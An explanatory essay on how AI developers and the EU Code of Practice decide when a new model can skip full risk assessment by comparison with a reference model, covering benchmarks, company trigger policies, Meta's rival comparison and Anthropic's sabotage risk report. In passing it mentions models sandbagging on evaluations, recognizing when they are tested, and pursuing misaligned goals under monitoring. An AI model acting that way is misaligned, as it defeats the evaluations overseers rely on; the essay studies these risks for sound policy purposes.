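The most detailed rule is in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. An appendix, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, relaxes some requirements for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

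The developer starts by choosing a safe reference model. This can be any model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or a later one that went through the full assessment with acceptable risks. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then counts as similar if it meets three conditions:

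- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- On light-weight benchmarks of both general ability and the dangerous ability, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that add no material risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably add material risk.

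The developer must also leave a margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference. It compares the models separately for each risk, so a model can count as similar to its predecessor in biology but not in cybersecurity.

The starting date allows comparisons with models that never had a full assessment under the Code, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. This matters less over time because few new frontier models score as low as those two. The comparison also covers safeguards, so a model that matched Claude Opus 4 in biology but had weaker filters would not qualify.

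### What the rule saves

A developer does not need to have independent outside evaluators test a similar model before release, give such evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model is similar for every risk, the developer can also skip the update it would otherwise have to send the EU's AI Office every six months for its most capable models.

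The rule mainly reduces outside scrutiny, because the Code still requires the developer to run its own evaluations. The developer decides that an outside check is unnecessary, using benchmarks it chose and ran. It must justify the decision to the AI Office, but it can submit the full report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The AI Office may therefore not discover a bad comparison until people are using the model.

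A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that its risks were not acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. In 2026, six months is long enough that the developer may have already replaced the new model.

### Elicitation and forecasts under the Code

For the evaluations that remain, the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Developers must at least match the relevant attackers' skill at elicitation and give the model the kinds of tools it will have when it is used. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had about six for o1-preview.

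Developers must also add a safety margin that accounts for underelicitation, later improvements to the model and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The last item makes a developer's past errors part of the evidence, so a developer whose earlier tests gave results one doubling too low on average, as in Example 3, should correct for that.

The Code also calls for explicit forecasts. For each of the main risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must include its assumptions and uncertainties. Most of the evaluation reports in the earlier cases included no such forecast. The AI Office receives the forecasts unredacted, but the public may see only a summary.

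These commitments gained force in August 2026, when the AI Office became able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or request that it withdraw a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these powers and reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. The EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that this did not change the August date for these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

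The similarity rule still leaves a lot to judgment because the Code does not define "negligible", "minor" or "material", the words on which most close cases depend. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Triggers in company policies

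Company policies tend to specify how much has to change before a model needs new tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The 2024 version compared each new model with the last one that was comprehensively assessed. It required another comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated.

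The time trigger covers improvements that barely increase training compute, such as GPT-4's post-training. Outsiders can't check the compute trigger. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it saw the company's estimates of effective compute but could not directly verify them.

In early 2026, Anthropic adopted a simpler trigger for sabotage risk reports, committing to write a new one for every frontier model that exceeds the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments". Its July 2026 threshold for automated research concerns the pace of progress, so an earlier model's test results cannot show whether the company has reached it.

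OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. It separates automated tests, which are practical to run on many models, from "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming. This division is sensible, but a deep dive helps only if the automated tests or some other warning prompts one.

Google DeepMind's framework, in its early 2025 version, relies on early warning evaluations with an alert threshold set below the dangerous level, so that the alert comes before a model can reach that level between two rounds of testing. The right gap between the two depends on how fast capabilities are growing. Suppose the dangerous level is a 12-hour time horizon and the developer tests every six months. If horizons double every 7 months, an alert at 6.6 hours is early enough. If they double every 3.5 months, the alert has to be at 3.7 hours.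 A developer that set the gap for the slower pace could pass the dangerous level without an alert if its progress then sped up.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways for a relative capability assessment to clear a new model. Either the new model scores below an earlier model that was safe to release without safeguards, or it scores about the same as an earlier model that needed safeguards and gets similar ones. The comparison takes days, while a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks.

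A small gain may be important when the model is close to the threshold. When the model is far below it, even a large measurement error would not mean the model was close to dangerous, so the developer may accept a modest improvement without further tests. The Forum also advises developers to investigate unexpectedly low scores, which can come from a faulty setup or from sandbagging. A lower score always satisfies the EU's benchmark condition, so that condition lacks this check.

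Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is an example of such an assessment. It assesses Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters and downloadable weights. Meta compared the model with three other open models, giving each ten attempts at every task in the last three rows.

| Cyber test | Code World Model | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
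| Knowledge questions | 63.6% | 69.0% | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| Cybench challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Average share of steps in attacks on ten machines | 41.0% | 53.7% | 41.9% | 54.2% |
| Exploitation tasks solved, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The model also scored no higher than the others in biology and chemistry. Meta concluded that releasing it would not add meaningfully to existing risks.

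The tests are too small to show that the models are equal. If the 40 Cybench challenges were a random sample for each model, the 95% margin on a difference between two models would be about 19 percentage points. The elicitation was also limited, because the agents had only a command line and Python, and Meta did no malicious fine-tuning. Meta assumed that attackers would not be experts in developing language models. That assumption is weak for open weights, since one expert can fine-tune the model and share the result with everyone. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss against an attacker with this expertise.

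Meta's conclusion is probably still right, mainly because none of the four models fully compromised any of the ten machines, even though Meta told them which kinds of flaws were present and supplied the answer to each step they failed. The dangerous ability in Meta's framework, compromising a well-protected corporate network without human help, is much harder. The failures therefore work as a rule-out test, and would do so even if the three rivals had been a poor choice.

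### A conclusion written to cover later models

Developers can also reuse a whole safety argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a summary of a talk by Bowman (2025). By the time the report came out in October 2025, Anthropic had released three newer models.

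The closing section of Anthropic (2025) sets out the conditions under which the report's conclusion would cover a later model. Anthropic planned for this reuse, so the report leaves out most evidence from Opus 4's use after release, because a new model would have no such evidence. Anthropic found that the conclusion covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

This kind of argument requires more than similar scores. Anthropic relied on Opus 4's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models and the monitoring around it. It warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these became much weaker. The argument could therefore fail to apply to a later model that matched Opus 4 on every benchmark but was better at recognizing tests, a change Anthropic had begun to see in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

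METR agreed that the risk was low for any model within the report's scope, and that Opus 4.1 was within it. The judgment that Opus 4.1 was in scope relied on redacted information about how the models differed, so the public could not reproduce it. METR also recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about a model's performance in advance. These predictions would strengthen a scope clause, because the old argument may not cover a model that departs from its forecast.

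The clause saved some work, but only for a minor update. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 went further, claiming that any model trained in the near future under the company's current standard practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. This claim extends to later models because of how they are trained, not because of earlier test scores, so it holds only as long as the training process stays much the same.

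### A model trained on new cyber tasks

An invented case shows how the EU rule would work. Model A has passed a full assessment, and its developer wants to replace it with Model B, whose training included thousands of new tasks about breaking into computer networks. The first four rows below list light-weight benchmarks, and the last lists a longer test that the developer would run only in a deeper assessment.

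| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 81% | 80% |
| Software engineering | 74% | 73% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 62% | 61% |
| Short hacking challenges | 95% | 95% |
| Simulated network attack, average steps completed of 32 | 9 | 19 |

B meets the benchmark condition for both biology and cybersecurity. But the developer knows that it trained B on cyber tasks and can foresee that this might add material risk, so B does not count as similar in cybersecurity. Outside evaluators must test B's cyber capabilities, and they would probably find the jump on the network attack. B can still count as similar in biology, which spares evaluators biology tests that would be unlikely to find anything.

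Bayes' rule shows why the developer's knowledge should matter. Suppose the lightweight benchmarks miss 40% of material increases in risk and correctly pass 95% of harmless models. If B's cyber training made a material increase 50% likely, a pass lowers that probability to 30%. For a routine successor with a 5% prior, a pass lowers it to 2%. The same scores can justify skipping an outside test for the routine successor but not for B.

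The rule is much weaker when the developer doesn't know about the difference. Suppose B had trained only on ordinary debugging, and this also made it better at exploiting flaws. The developer might see no reason to expect more cyber risk, and the saturated hacking test would not reveal any. Two real models showed such a gap, with Claude Opus 4.6 nearly matching Claude Mythos Preview on Cybench but falling far behind it in the Firefox test. Mythos Preview would have failed the EU comparison because of its general scores, but a more specialized model might pass.

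B's slightly lower general scores could also come from a scaffold that suits A better, as happened at first with o1-preview. The Code's elicitation requirements should prevent this mistake, but a developer that hopes to show similarity has little incentive to find out that its new model is stronger. The AI Office could reduce both problems by requiring developers to use at least one unsaturated test for each risk and to check that extra elicitation does not help B much more than A.

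### Many small steps

Even if each comparison is sound, the total increase in risk can be large, as OpenAI argued when it added safeguards to ChatGPT agent. The size of the increase depends on whether the reference model changes. Suppose each new model is truly 1 point better than the last on a cyber benchmark, a developer treats differences of up to 3 points as negligible, and the measured difference between two models has a standard deviation of 1 point.

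| New model | Chance of passing against the previous model | Chance of passing against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 98% | 98% |
| 2nd | 98% | 84% |
| 3rd | 98% | 50% |
| 4th | 98% | 16% |
| 5th | 98% | 2% |

If the reference moves with every release, there is roughly an 80% chance that ten models in a row pass. The tenth would be 10 points above the last model that outsiders had to test.

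The Code does not explicitly state whether a model that qualified as similar to a reference model can itself serve as a later reference. A later reference must have completed "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". On a strict reading, a model that skipped outside testing has not done so, because the Code elsewhere describes the exempted work as part of that process. On a looser reading, the model has completed the process if it did everything required of it. The strict reading is better, since the looser one would allow the chain in the table's middle column. The AI Office could settle this with a sentence of guidance.

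Anthropic's rules avoided a chain of comparisons between successive models by using a fixed reference point. Its 2024 policy measured change since the last comprehensive assessment, and its 2026 commitment on sabotage uses Opus 4.5 as the reference, however many models follow. A time limit also helps because it applies even if no one notices a difference.

Comparisons with rivals' models create the same problem across a whole industry. If every open model may match or slightly exceed the best existing one, the baseline can rise indefinitely without any release seeming to add risk. A reasonable argument for this approach is that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally dangerous one. But that argument doesn't apply to a company that compares a new model with one it hosts itself, because it can still restrict both. Meta's comparison was fairly strict in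 this respect, because its three reference models all dated from 2025.

Reusing results from earlier models saves considerable effort. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 between December 2025 and March 2026. At 20 business days each, testing all three would have taken outside evaluators twelve weeks. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and testing a near-copy leaves them less time for a model like Mythos Preview.

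A fixed reference would still avoid most of those tests. In the table's right-hand column, a developer would typically get two or three exemptions before a model failed the comparison, and a full assessment of that model would provide a new reference. Outside evaluators would then test about one model in three, and the untested models would rarely be more than 3 or 4 points above the last one tested. That seems a good trade-off far below a danger threshold, but within a few points of the threshold, the developer should test every model.
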